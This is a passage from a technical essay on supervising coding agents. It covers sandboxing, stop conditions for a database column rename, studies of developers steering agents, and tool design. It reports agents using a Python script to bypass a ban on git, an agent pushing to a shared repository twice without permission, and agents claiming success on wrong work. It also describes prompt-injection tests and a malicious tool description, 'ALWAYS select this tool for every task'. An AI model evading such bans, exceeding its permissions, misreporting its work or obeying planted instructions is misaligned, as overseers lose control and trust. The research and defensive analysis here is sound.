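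Gergely adds three conditions for repeating the feat: a motivated engineer who knows the code well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will go. The first condition makes Bun a weaker example of an unattended run than it may seem, because Sumner, who probably knew Bun best, spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows and reading their output. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions that produced the code rather than fixing the code by hand. This was still much less supervision than a million lines would normally need.

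### Runs that last overnight

Other teams run agents at night on smaller jobs. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's customers. One is Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. Its agents try to improve the scores the company uses to evaluate its driving software. An agent studies the cases the software missed, runs experiments and uses the new score to choose its next attempt. One agent, which the engineer Kai Zhou started at 10 p.m., worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Another Nuro team uses the same method to reduce the memory a program needs.

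Progress on these jobs can be measured with a number, which makes them good candidates for an unattended run. Vorwerck doesn't report whether anyone merged the three pull requests. Vendors are also likely to feature their happier customers in customer stories.

The same engineers are more careful when a mistake could affect other people. Zhou reviews each comment on a colleague's pull request before the agent sends it. At the software company Gusto, work across several repositories used to stall because the agent had to ask for access to each folder, but now the agent works without interruption. Chad Kunsman, an engineer there, still goes back to checking every tool call by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure.

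### Freedom inside a container

Vyskočil and colleagues want agents to run for long periods without supervision, but they assume that an agent may do anything, whether through a mistake, a trick by an outsider or malice. They don't trust step-by-step approval, because most developers would sooner or later click "allow all". They say lists of forbidden commands fail too, citing reports of agents that used a Python script to get around a ban on git, the standard tool for managing repositories. Written instructions work only some of the time, and a second model watching the first might fall for the same trick.

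Their answer is to control what the agent can reach, and leave it alone within those limits. Terok, their free software, has four safeguards:

- The agent works in a container, a sealed-off environment on the developer's computer. It can install or delete whatever it likes there without touching the rest of the machine.
- A firewall blocks outgoing connections unless the user has allowed them.
- The agent saves its changes to a stand-in copy of the repository. A person looks at the result and decides what goes on to the real one.
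- Passwords and access keys stay outside the container. Terok adds them to the agent's messages on the way out, so the agent can use a service without ever seeing the key.

A person still reviews the code, but at the end instead of command by command. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this review is a burden, especially if an agent has tried to hide something. Vaughan similarly worries that the longer an agent works toward a goal unsupervised, the harder its work is to verify.

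The paper presents a design but no experiment testing it. It also assumes that the agent can't escape the container. For work across several systems, the larger difficulty is probably the firewall. If the online shop's agent has no connection to the live database, it can't drop the `zip` column, which is a better guarantee than a sentence in the specification, but it also can't find out which programs are reading that column. Opening the connection would solve this, but the firewall would then allow destructive commands as well as harmless queries. The shop could instead give the agent a read-only account or a recent copy of the query log.

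### A stop condition for the postal code

"All tests pass" is a useless stop condition for the shop's rename because the tests already pass before the agent starts. "No file mentions `zip`" is worse, because an agent could meet it by dropping the old column immediately and also renaming the code that handles compressed archives.

A better condition needs a test copy of the whole shop and a script that tries out the release on it. Using OpenAI's six parts, it might read:

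> Prepare one pull request for each step of the release, in order, and continue until `check-rename` succeeds. The script applies the steps to the test shop one at a time, and at each step it runs the tests with the old and new versions of every program side by side. From when the old values are copied until the orders service stops writing `zip`, both columns must match for every address, and the old and new nightly jobs must produce identical files. Do not change the script, the existing tests or the rules for valid postal codes. Use only the four repositories and the test shop, and do not merge anything. After each attempt, note what failed and what to try next. Stop after 40 turns, or if the same check fails three times in a row, and report what is blocking progress.

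The one-line SQL rename would fail this check immediately, but the agent can work out for itself how to send both names in messages or copy the addresses in batches. The shop could run the script from a Stop hook, so neither the working model nor the evaluator has to judge whether the work succeeded.

Somebody has to write `check-rename`, and that may take longer than the rename. If the agent writes it, a person should read it closely, because the agent won't test programs it doesn't know about. The test shop wouldn't include the accounts department's monthly report, for instance, so the script could succeed even if the rename broke the report.

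Meeting the condition also wouldn't prove that the rename is finished or correct. The specification required seven days without a live query that uses `zip`, which an overnight run can't establish. Copying a few thousand test addresses is a poor guide to how long the real table will take, or whether it contains odd entries from years ago. The script can't confirm that every machine is running the new orders service before the next step begins. The agent could have all the pull requests ready by morning, but people would still have to release them one at a time over the following weeks.

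## The case for a person who steers during the work

A specification and a stop condition work only if somebody can say beforehand what the result should be. Practitioners who prefer to steer think people often work this out only once they have something to look at. Suppose the online shop's agent drafts the last step of the rename and makes `postal_code` a required column, as `zip` used to be. A developer who reads the draft remembers that Hong Kong has no postal codes. Until then, nobody had considered whether the column could stay blank permanently.

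People who favor steering during the work also argue that a developer can't know how closely to watch an agent in one part of the code before seeing how it performs there. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) argue in *Hedwig* that instruction files and permission settings often assume a stable preference that a developer can state in advance. In practice, the preference shifts as the developer gains or loses trust in the agent and moves between tasks with different stakes. So a person should stay available during the work to tighten or loosen control.

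### What session logs show

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories. They note that developers rarely give a complete specification at the start, and refine their requests turn by turn. Using a language model, they identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In about 27% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, often because the request left a gap. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages.

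Only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible resolution in the logs, and 91.49% of those resolutions took an explicit correction from the developer. Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if a developer objected, which left out mistakes that agents noticed and repaired by themselves and so weakens the support for steering.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its output in another 45.7%. The agents rarely asked for clarification, so users had to notice problems themselves.

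However, these logs don't quite fit the idea that developers discover their goal as they go. The most common type of user, whom Baumann and colleagues call the "expert nitpicker", corrects the agent in detail while keeping the same goal. Users changed direction midway in only 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. People probably discover a missing detail more often than a new goal. Looking at partial results helps them notice such details, but a better specification might have prevented some of the corrections.

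*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI gave its agents. An intervention could be a quick answer or the rescue of a failing run, so the figure is a poor measure of how much steering these tasks took.

### Approving a plan and working in small steps

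Steering usually starts before the agent changes anything, in a read-only mode such as Claude Code's plan mode, where the developer questions, edits and approves the agent's plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) calls this co-planning. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them also from Microsoft. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. Another writes the few crucial lines of code by hand when the planning conversation gets stuck, and gives them to the agent as a pattern.

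Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 professionals at work and surveyed 99 more between August and October 2025. Of the 11 who were building new features, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one had the agent polish a human plan. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median across all 13 was 1.8 steps per prompt. One survey respondent didn't use agents for intricate, many-step changes that need coordinating between codebases, which fairly describes the shop's rename. Models have improved since then, so developers may well hand over larger pieces now.

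For the shop, the most useful part of the plan would be a list of every program the agent found that reads `zip`. A developer could send that list to colleagues, and somebody in accounts might point out that their monthly report is missing. This takes almost no effort before the work starts, but it depends on asking the right person and on somebody reading the plan properly. Several of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees also relied on the plan when they reviewed the finished work, assuming the agent had followed it.

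After approval, the agent works up to a milestone and checks in, pausing to ask the developer before going on. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey that asked 203 developers where these pauses should come. About 65% wanted one before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when the instructions were ambiguous. When developers had stepped in themselves, the most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). About half had stepped in because it changed more than they had asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

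Developers can also control some parts of the code more closely than others. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one person who lets agents "run wild" on prototypes and another who reads and approves every line of serious software. In the shop, a developer might let the agent edit the website freely but want to see each change to the database and the deployment settings.

It is less clear how carefully people match control to the work. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Much of the rest could come from developers each varying their control in their own way. The result supports the claim that no single setting suits everyone, but also suggests habit may matter more than risk. Wu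 and colleagues note that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, which makes finer control harder.

### Thirty-two corrections in two repositories

A developer writing on techtrenches.dev describes a job that covered two repositories, about 50 files and 17 pull requests. The agent, Claude Code, first read the task and the visual design. It then planned in read-only mode, with two or three subagents exploring the existing code. The plan listed the changes to each file, their order, and how to test the result end to end.

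Two other subagents reviewed the plan before the developer saw it. For a redesign of the chat page, they found 12 problems in two passes, including a width change that would have affected every user. The developer reports that the plan is usually still missing something when it reaches human approval.

After the agent had written the code, the job still needed 32 corrections to code, appearance, process and merging. The most serious problem was a security hole that let any user write into any chat by changing an identifier in the request. A reviewing subagent caught it, although it ran on the same model that had written the code. The developer, who is the only source for this account, says none of the 32 problems reached customers.

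Other agents did much of the checking, but the developer's best contribution was to notice a problem they had missed. A single rule hid both the copy button and the like and dislike buttons from visitors who hadn't logged in, and two reviewing agents approved it. The developer saw that copying text changes nothing on the server, whereas a rating has to be stored under a user's name, and had the agent split the rule in two.

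Twice, the agent also sent its changes to the shared repository without asking. The developer responded with a standing instruction never to do so without explicit permission, even if the approved plan lists it as a step. Earlier, ten small repairs to the page's appearance had led to a rule about checking the design first, which the developer says cut such repairs by about 80%. Corrections made during one job can therefore become advance instructions for the next, but only after somebody has noticed the mistakes.

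### How often to stop

Checking an agent's work takes time, but so does fixing a mistake that nobody notices until the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate when a person should check, using the probability that each step is correct and the time needed to check the work, find a mistake and have the agent redo the steps after it. If that probability is 0.9, a ten-step task has about a 35% chance of having every step correct (0.9¹⁰). At 0.99, the chance is about 90%, and frequent checks would be harder to justify.

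Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people, who each supervised an agent in two ways, with check-ins during the task and with a single check at the end. Check-ins cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came from early mistakes, where check-ins saved about 29% of the time. They saved about 2% when the mistake came in the middle and made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

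The tasks were online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, so the exact percentages don't transfer to code. But the reason for the pattern, that an early mistake spoils everything built on it, probably applies to code too. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) gives a hint of this. It describes LivePlan, an automatic monitor that sends corrections to an agent repairing software. LivePlan turned 244 failed runs into successes, and in every one the first correction came in the first third of the run. This doesn't prove that early corrections work better, because the monitor may have sent corrections just as early in runs that still failed.

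Some steps should also be judged by their risk rather than by time. In the shop, the riskiest action is the last one, dropping the `zip` column. Pausing before it is worthwhile even if the agent is nearly always right, and Zhou and colleagues suggest studying compulsory check-ins for such high-stakes actions.

### An agent that learns when to ask

Shukla and colleagues wanted an agent that could work out when a particular developer would want to be asked. They first surveyed 21 software engineers, 20 of whom had at least eight years' programming experience. The engineers worried most about subtle bugs that get through review (13 of 21) and about losing their own understanding of the code (12). But they didn't want constant interruptions. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected came up.

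Hedwig is a prototype coding agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It separates instructions into hard constraints and softer guidance. The harness enforces hard constraints, such as "never write to files under config/prod/", whatever the model does. Softer guidance, such as a preference for reusing existing code, goes into the prompt when it is relevant to the task, and the model has to interpret it. Hedwig shows the developer how it has classified each new rule before saving it.

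Hedwig scores any proposed action that the hard constraints don't settle, using a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a set of features into a probability. Its 13 features include the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In the team's demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also went ahead, but Hedwig marked them for the developer to look at afterwards. Hedwig checked in with the developer about anything below 0.20.

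Each decision by the developer adjusts the weights for that repository. Hedwig becomes more careful with a file after three refusals and asks fewer questions about one after five approvals. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area, such as the code other programs call, without resetting the rest. Hedwig doesn't give the language model the scores, but the model can start a check-in of its own when it is unsure. In the demonstration, it paused to ask which of two designs a new function should follow. Hedwig saved the answer and put it in the prompt for the next session, so the model didn't need to ask again.

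Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks in the same program, totaling 11 edits. They invented a cautious developer and a permissive one. Hedwig learned from 20 made-up decisions by each, repeated three times, while Claude Code got each developer's preferences as written rules in CLAUDE.md. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which edits needed a check-in.

| Invented developer | Agent | Check-ins | Needed check-ins made | Needless check-ins |
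|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code with written rules | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code with written rules | 0 | None needed | 0 |

With no written rules, Claude Code made none of the four check-ins the cautious developer needed. Shukla and colleagues consider Hedwig's errors the less harmful kind, because a needless question takes about two seconds, while a missed one can let an unreviewed change through. Two seconds seems too low an estimate for someone who has to stop other work and remember what the task was.

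The test is far too small to show which agent is better, as Shukla and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each condition once, on routine edits, with no real developers. Hedwig had a history to learn from, while Claude Code had none. The count also left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, which don't depend on the developer's preferences.

There is also little evidence yet that the learning has much effect. Hedwig checked in six times for the cautious developer and four times for the permissive one. The appendix reports a separate exercise. According to the paper's description of the weights, training on the cautious developer's decisions made risky kinds of change count slightly more in favour of automatic approval, and training on the permissive developer's decisions did the opposite. Either the description has the sign reversed or the model learned something other than caution.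 Separating hard constraints from softer guidance still looks useful, because it doesn't depend on the learning.

### One person and many agents

The main objection to steering is that a person's attention doesn't grow with the number of agents. If ten agents each stop for a question every 20 minutes, their developer faces a new question every two minutes, usually about a different task. Nobody could have read the Bun rewrite as fast as its agents wrote it, let alone corrected it.

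In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was among the hardest. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to say this, though the correlation was weak (0.24).

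Even a single agent can be hard to steer. Most of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees rarely watched their agents work, and two said that correcting an agent mid-run was unreliable. One of them stops the agent, rewrites the prompt and starts again.

Supporters of steering can reply that it doesn't require constant watching. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that their interviewees could stop watching because they had already agreed on a plan and divided the work into small tasks. The agent, or a tool like Hedwig, can then alert the developer when a decision is needed, and a monitor like LivePlan can make some routine corrections. One person can also steer many agents at once if they are doing similar work, as Sumner did with Bun by changing the workflow's instructions instead of correcting each agent.

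This answer works well for the shop, where one plan covers all four repositories and only a few of its steps need a decision. It works less well for ten unrelated features, each with its own design choices. The number of agents a developer can steer then depends on how many decisions they can make well in a day, and better timing of the questions won't raise that number much.

Many developers would rather set firmer limits on agents than answer more questions from them. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and about a third of the 175 answers mentioned limits such as permissions, approval points and protection for sensitive data. One developer wanted to decide exactly what an agent could access, change, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action". Part of the work then happens before the agent starts, when somebody chooses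 which tools and systems it can reach.

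## Choosing the agent's tools: a few general ones or a large catalogue

An agent with a shell, the program that runs typed commands, can search code, edit files, run tests and reach most online services. Some developers give it little else. Others connect it to a catalogue of ready-made tools for their issue tracker, chat, logs and databases, each built for one job. The two approaches differ in how much of the context window they use and how easily a team can limit what the agent does.

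### How a tool reaches the model

The model never sees a tool's code. The harness gives it a definition, which consists of a name, a description and a list of parameters, the values the model has to fill in. The following definition, modelled on an example in Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, would let an agent query the online shop's database:

```
{
  "name": "query_shop_db",
  "description": "Run one SQL query on the shop's database and get the matching rows as JSON.",
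  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "sql": {"type": "string", "description": "The query to run"}
    },
    "required": ["sql"]
  }
}
```

To count the shop's addresses, the model returns the tool's name and a value for `sql`, and the harness passes both to the program that implements the tool.

The tool's description mentions only queries, but SQL commands can also change and delete data. If the program behind the tool logs in to the database with full rights, the model could send the one-line command that renames `zip`, and the database would run it. The database account's permissions limit what the model can do through the tool, regardless of the description.

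MCP, which Anthropic launched in November 2024, standardises how services offer such definitions. A company writes one MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and runs them on request, and any harness that supports the standard can connect to it. Before MCP, developers generally had to write a separate integration for each pairing of agent and service, according to Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) reports records of 367,174 MCP tools from five public registries, though some tools appear in more than one.

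### How much room the definitions take

The database definition above takes roughly 100 tokens. Real definitions are usually longer because they describe more parameters. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives approximate figures for five common services, and the last column shows the average number of tokens per tool.

| Service | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
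|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code) | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack (chat) | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry (error reports) | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana (monitoring) | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk (logs) | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

Adding Jira, an issue tracker, increases the tool definitions from 55,000 tokens to 72,000. That is more than a third of a 200,000-token context window, before the developer has typed anything. Anthropic has seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens. Because the harness resends the prompt with every call, the definitions take up this space throughout the task. Providers charge less for repeated text, but it uses just as much of the window.

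### Tool search

One remedy is to keep most tool definitions out of the prompt until the agent needs them. With tool search, the model starts with a search tool and a few others that the developer has chosen to load every time. If it needs to open a pull request, it searches for something like "github", and the search adds up to five matching definitions to the conversation, where they stay available for later steps. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the search covers the names and descriptions of both the tools and their parameters.

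In November 2025, Anthropic introduced a Tool Search Tool, which lets the model find and load tools as it needs them. In Anthropic's example, this cut the tokens loaded at the start from about 77,000 to 8,700. On internal tests with large catalogues, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The smaller gain for the newer model may mean that more capable models perform better with a long list of tools, although two models are too few to show a trend.

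Tool search began as a beta feature that developers had to switch on. It is now the default in several products, including Anthropic's kit for building agents and recent versions of Kiro, as Kiro's *Tool Search* explains. *MCP Tool Search Goes Default* (2026) reports the same change for Codex CLI in version 0.142.2. Copilot's command-line agent uses it only when it has more than roughly 30 tools, because GitHub considers the saving too small with fewer.

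A search can miss a tool with a vague description. Anthropic's example is `query_db_orders`, described as "Execute order query", which would be easier to find if the description said that the tool can look up orders by date, status or amount. Tool search also doesn't restrict what the agent can do. A tool that deletes customer records takes up no room in the context window until the model finds it, but the model can still find and call it.

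### Calling tools from code

Tool results also take up room in the context window. Suppose the shop's agent has to check that `zip` and `postal_code` match for 300,000 addresses. With ordinary tool calls, every row passes through the context window and the model has to compare the two fields by reading them. With programmatic tool calling (Anthropic's term; others call it code mode), the model writes a short script that fetches the rows, compares the two fields and prints the number of mismatches. Only that number enters the context window, so the model doesn't see the customers' addresses.

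The savings depend heavily on the task. Anthropic first advertised a reduction from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 in an illustrative example. Later that month, it reported an average saving of 37% on complex research tasks. Its current documentation reports 38% fewer billed input tokens and no change in accuracy on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools. On a customer-service benchmark where the model made only one or two calls per turn, the feature cost about 8% more and scores stayed the same. A script saves little if the model has to read each result before choosing the next call.

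In Anthropic's version, the script pauses at each tool call and sends the request to the developer's program, which can still refuse any one of 50 calls. Scripts in Anthropic's API can't call tools provided through the API's own MCP connector, which is surprising given how Anthropic first presented the idea.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested code mode in a simulated company with 12 services and 42 tools. Three fairly small open models each attempted 119 tasks, such as adding up invoices or looking something up in one system to change it in another. Rai fixed the main comparisons before the final runs and later added the test in the last column. That test left out the notes telling the model what each tool returns, such as a list of invoices with an amount and a date.

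| Model | Ordinary tool calls | Code mode | Code mode without notes on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Code mode used 70 to 90% fewer tokens than ordinary calls. The gains in success rate for Qwen and Nemotron are unlikely to be due to chance, but Gemma's could be. Without the notes, two of the three models did worse than with ordinary calls, probably because a model writing a script has to assume the format of the results in advance, while a model making one call at a time sees each result before it continues. Rai wrote the notes by hand, and all the tasks came from 21 templates, so a real catalogue with patchy documentation could give different results.

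Rai also enlarged the catalogue for Qwen, testing it on ten tasks at each size. With ordinary calls, Qwen solved nine tasks with 42 tools, eight with 200, and none with 2,000, because the tool definitions no longer fitted in the context window. In code mode, where it searched for tools itself, it solved all ten tasks with 42 and with 200 tools, and nine with 2,000.

### The case for a shell

Code mode turns a catalogue into something like a programming library. Supporters of the shell would skip the catalogue. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, says he no longer uses MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and ordinary code libraries do the same jobs.

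A shell needs only one short definition. Models learn common commands such as `git` in training, and for an unfamiliar program the agent can print the help text, which takes up context only in that session. The agent can also send the output of one command straight into another. If no existing program does the job, the agent writes one.

Rai also cites some experimental support for this from outside his own results, a comparison by Patel and colleagues in which writing code matched or beat ordinary tool calls for 11 of 14 models. But those tests measure whether the agent completes its task. Someone responsible for a live database also has to consider what else the agent could do with the same access.

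### The case for narrow tools

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) illustrates the usual alternative with a banking agent that has separate tools to read a balance, withdraw, deposit and transfer money. Each tool contains checks that reject prohibited transactions. In the online shop, a `refund_order` tool could refuse to pay back more than the customer spent. The program behind the tool would hold the key to the payment service, so the agent could give refunds but couldn't use the key for anything else.

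A check like this runs on every call, unlike a rule in the prompt. Narrow tools also make an agent's record easier to read. A reviewer learns more from "Refunded order 4117, €30" than from a page of shell commands.

A short list may also offer some protection against attackers. Rai planted malicious instructions in tool results. They succeeded in 14.8% of runs when Qwen had all the tools and made ordinary calls, in 9.3% of runs in code mode, and in none of 108 runs when it had only the two or three tools chosen for the task. With the short list, the tool the attacker needed was usually missing. The test was very small, with only six tasks and attacks that Rai wrote, so the zero is weak evidence of safety.

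Somebody has to write each narrow tool and update it when the service changes. Narrow tools also protect nothing if the agent can get around them. If the agent can use its shell to open a settings file that contains the payment key, it can issue refunds above the limit in `refund_order`. So the shop would have to take away the general access when it adds the narrow tool, which supporters of the shell don't want to do.

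### A coding agent in business software

Ivanov and colleagues tested the shell approach outside software development. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, an open-source program for managing sales, stock, purchasing and staff records. The agent had one tool, a shell, along with database credentials, a folder for temporary files, and basic examples of five kinds of Odoo record. It had to work out the rest. One task was to supply two customers with 40 and 30 chairs within their deadlines and budgets, while keeping a profit margin of at least 25% and spending as little as possible on materials. A separate program then checked the final state of the database.

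On ten easy tasks, such as creating an order or choosing the cheapest supplier, the agent reliably scored above 80% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ivanov and colleagues then ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 20 tasks of increasing difficulty. As the tasks got harder, the solutions first became more expensive than necessary, and on the hardest tasks the agent no longer met the requirements.

Some errors occurred because the agent misjudged how the business and the code were connected. When told to order only from American suppliers, it ignored the country field in the supplier records and chose companies with names containing words like "American" or "Northern". When asked to scrap water-damaged circuit boards, it assumed they would be in a fridge, searched for a storage location of that name, found nothing, and concluded that someone had already thrown them away. It also split up an employee's holiday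 although the rules required consecutive days.

The agent nearly always reported success. Ivanov and colleagues suggest this is because a misspelled field name produces an error message, which lets the agent correct it, but Odoo accepts an order from the wrong supplier without one. The shop has the same problem, because all its programs still run if the agent renames a heading in the parcel carrier's file.

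A narrow tool that lists suppliers by country would probably have prevented the first mistake, and one that shows where an item is stored might have prevented the second, but the study had no comparison group of agents with such tools. Ivanov and colleagues also point out that each special tool fixes only one kind of failure. Both models are now more than a year old, so current agents may well handle harder tasks. Even with better models, business software will rarely report a wrong decision as an error.

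### How the number of tools affects the choice

Longer lists seem to make models worse at choosing tools, apart from the space they take. *HumanMCP* (2026) gave three small models lists of 10, 50 and 100 tools. All three scored about ten points lower with the longest list than with the shortest. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports a drop of 10 to 16 points when a model is given 100 candidates instead of 10, which also uses ten times as many tokens.

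Differences in task difficulty can confound such results. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), which tests agents that operate a computer's screen, accuracy dropped sharply as the number of available tools increased. But accuracy on those tasks also tended to drop for agents that had no MCP tools, so the tasks with many tools were harder.

Anthropic says Claude gets worse at choosing tools once it has 30 to 50 of them, which is close to GitHub's threshold of about 30. These are rules of thumb from companies that sell tool search, and the right number probably depends on how similar the tools are. An agent is unlikely to confuse a calendar with a log search, but Anthropic lists wrong choices between tools like `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel` among the most common failures.

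Making the list too short causes a different error. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), a search picked tools from a catalogue of 121, and its first suggestion was correct 92.1% of the time. A harness that showed only that suggestion would leave the model without the right tool in the other 7.9% of cases.

### How wording affects the choice

Li and colleagues studied what makes a model choose one tool over another that does the same job. They gave five models 50 requests for each of five tasks, such as sending an email or creating a pull request. In the main experiment, the tools differed in only one respect at a time: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters. The researchers also varied the order of the list.

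The parameters mattered most. When two email tools were identical except that one called the recipient's address `to` and the other `recipient_id`, the models chose the second in only 1 to 10% of trials. When the second tool called it `receiver` instead, they chose it in 35 to 51%. The name `recipient_id` seems to suggest a customer number instead of an email address. Giving both tools the same explanation of the field removed the difference, so adding one line to a definition can be enough to fix the problem.

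Models usually chose a suitable tool when the request ruled another one out. If the user wanted to copy someone in and only one tool had a `cc` field, all five models chose it every time. But when that tool also used `recipient_id`, three models chose it in only 53 to 67% of trials. In the remaining trials, they picked a tool that couldn't copy anyone in.

A tool's description can also be written to mislead a model. Rai added a harmful tool to a catalogue and had a language model choose which tools the agent would see. When the description included "ALWAYS select this tool for every task", the model selected the tool in 39 of 39 tasks. It never selected either of two milder versions. Because tool descriptions become part of the prompt, a company that connects its agent to an outside MCP server lets someone else write part of that prompt.

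### What an agent picks when nobody decides

When two tools differ only in name, models mostly choose the one listed first. Li and colleagues found that all five models did so in 92 to 100% of trials when the task was to place an order. Nobody has really decided which tool to use then, and a harness that lists the same tools in a different sequence could get a different result.

Agents face similar choices among code libraries and outside services. An agent told only to copy the old postal codes in batches might add a new library for background jobs, even though the shop already has one. Li and colleagues didn't test libraries, and the causes may be different for them, since a model can draw on its training data and on whatever it finds in the repository. The duplicated services at mabl seem to have come from missing information more than from a preference. In either case, the simplest fix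 is to name the preferred libraries and services in the context file and have a reviewer check any new dependency in a pull request.

### Skills

An agent may have the right tools and still use them in the wrong order. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. At the start of a session, the model sees only each skill's name and a short description. According to *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026), it reads the full file, SKILL.md, once it judges the skill relevant. A context file, by contrast, takes up room in every session. A skill gives the agent no new access, because the agent follows the instructions with the tools it already has.

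Experiments on whether skills help have produced mixed results. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) compared agents with and without skills on programming tasks. A skill was useful when it supplied a procedure the agent wouldn't otherwise have followed, but a template could hinder the agent if it conflicted with the task. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) summarises a study by Zhou and colleagues of 49 tasks from that benchmark, in which skills changed how the agents worked but hardly changed how many tasks they completed.

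In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang (2026) tested 31 public skills on 1,000 web-development tasks. One control group got irrelevant text of the same length, to separate the effect of the advice from that of a longer prompt. When skills did harm, it was mostly on easy early tasks. A skill's success with one model was often a poor guide to what would work for another. Among the helpful skills, lists of mistakes to avoid helped more than long examples.

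*Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence* (2026) reports better results. Skills derived from existing code improved results in 57 of 72 comparisons, with average gains of 2.3 to 7.4 points. The models used the skills to review an answer they had already written, and the control group did the same review without them. This differs from the ordinary use of skills, where the model reads the instructions before it starts.

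*SciVisAgentBench* (2026) reports that general coding agents did worse than agents with purpose-built MCP tools on tasks with microscope images. The researchers then had a coding agent study one of the purpose-built agents and write a skill describing what it could do. With that skill, both models tested improved, and token use fell by about half. At least some of the advantage of purpose-built tools may therefore be knowledge that fits in a text file, though a text file can't take the place of checks or credentials.

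Small differences in these studies deserve some suspicion. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* re-examined SkillsBench, another widely used test, and found fewer apparent drops in performance than random variation between runs would produce. One harness had also added 48 skills of its own in most runs. A team that uses a skill often can run its own comparison, and may even be able to have an agent edit the skill. In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that a coding agent could improve skills on five benchmarks without guidance, as long as it had a score to measure them by.

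### Tools for the postal code

The shop can use both approaches, with a shell where mistakes are cheap and narrow tools where they aren't. Its agent needs four tools:

- A shell in a container holds the four repositories and the test shop. The agent can try anything there, including the one-line rename.
- `open_pull_request` proposes changes to the four repositories but can't merge them. The access key stays with the tool.
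- `list_table_readers` takes the name of a table and a number of days. It searches a copy of the live database's query log and returns each account that read the table, the columns it asked for, and the time of its last query.
- `list_running_versions` shows which version of each program is running on which machine.

With so few tools, tool search would only add a step. The last two tools supply facts that the code can't. The log tool searches by table because a program can request every column without naming `zip`. If the agent asks for 40 days of logs instead of seven, it should also see the accounts department's monthly report, provided the report logs in under its own account. The tool's description should explain both points and what the results look like.

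The agent gets no tool for the live database itself. A pair called `query_test_db` and `query_live_db` would be a bad idea even with a warning in the description, since similar names are where models tend to go wrong. Write access during the seven steps of the specification looks like this:

| Step | Change to the live database | Who can write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an empty `postal_code` column | The release system, after a person merges the pull request |
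| 2 | Save new addresses in both columns | The orders service, with its usual account |
| 3 | Copy the old values | A temporary account that can change only `postal_code`; a database engineer starts the script and removes the account afterwards |
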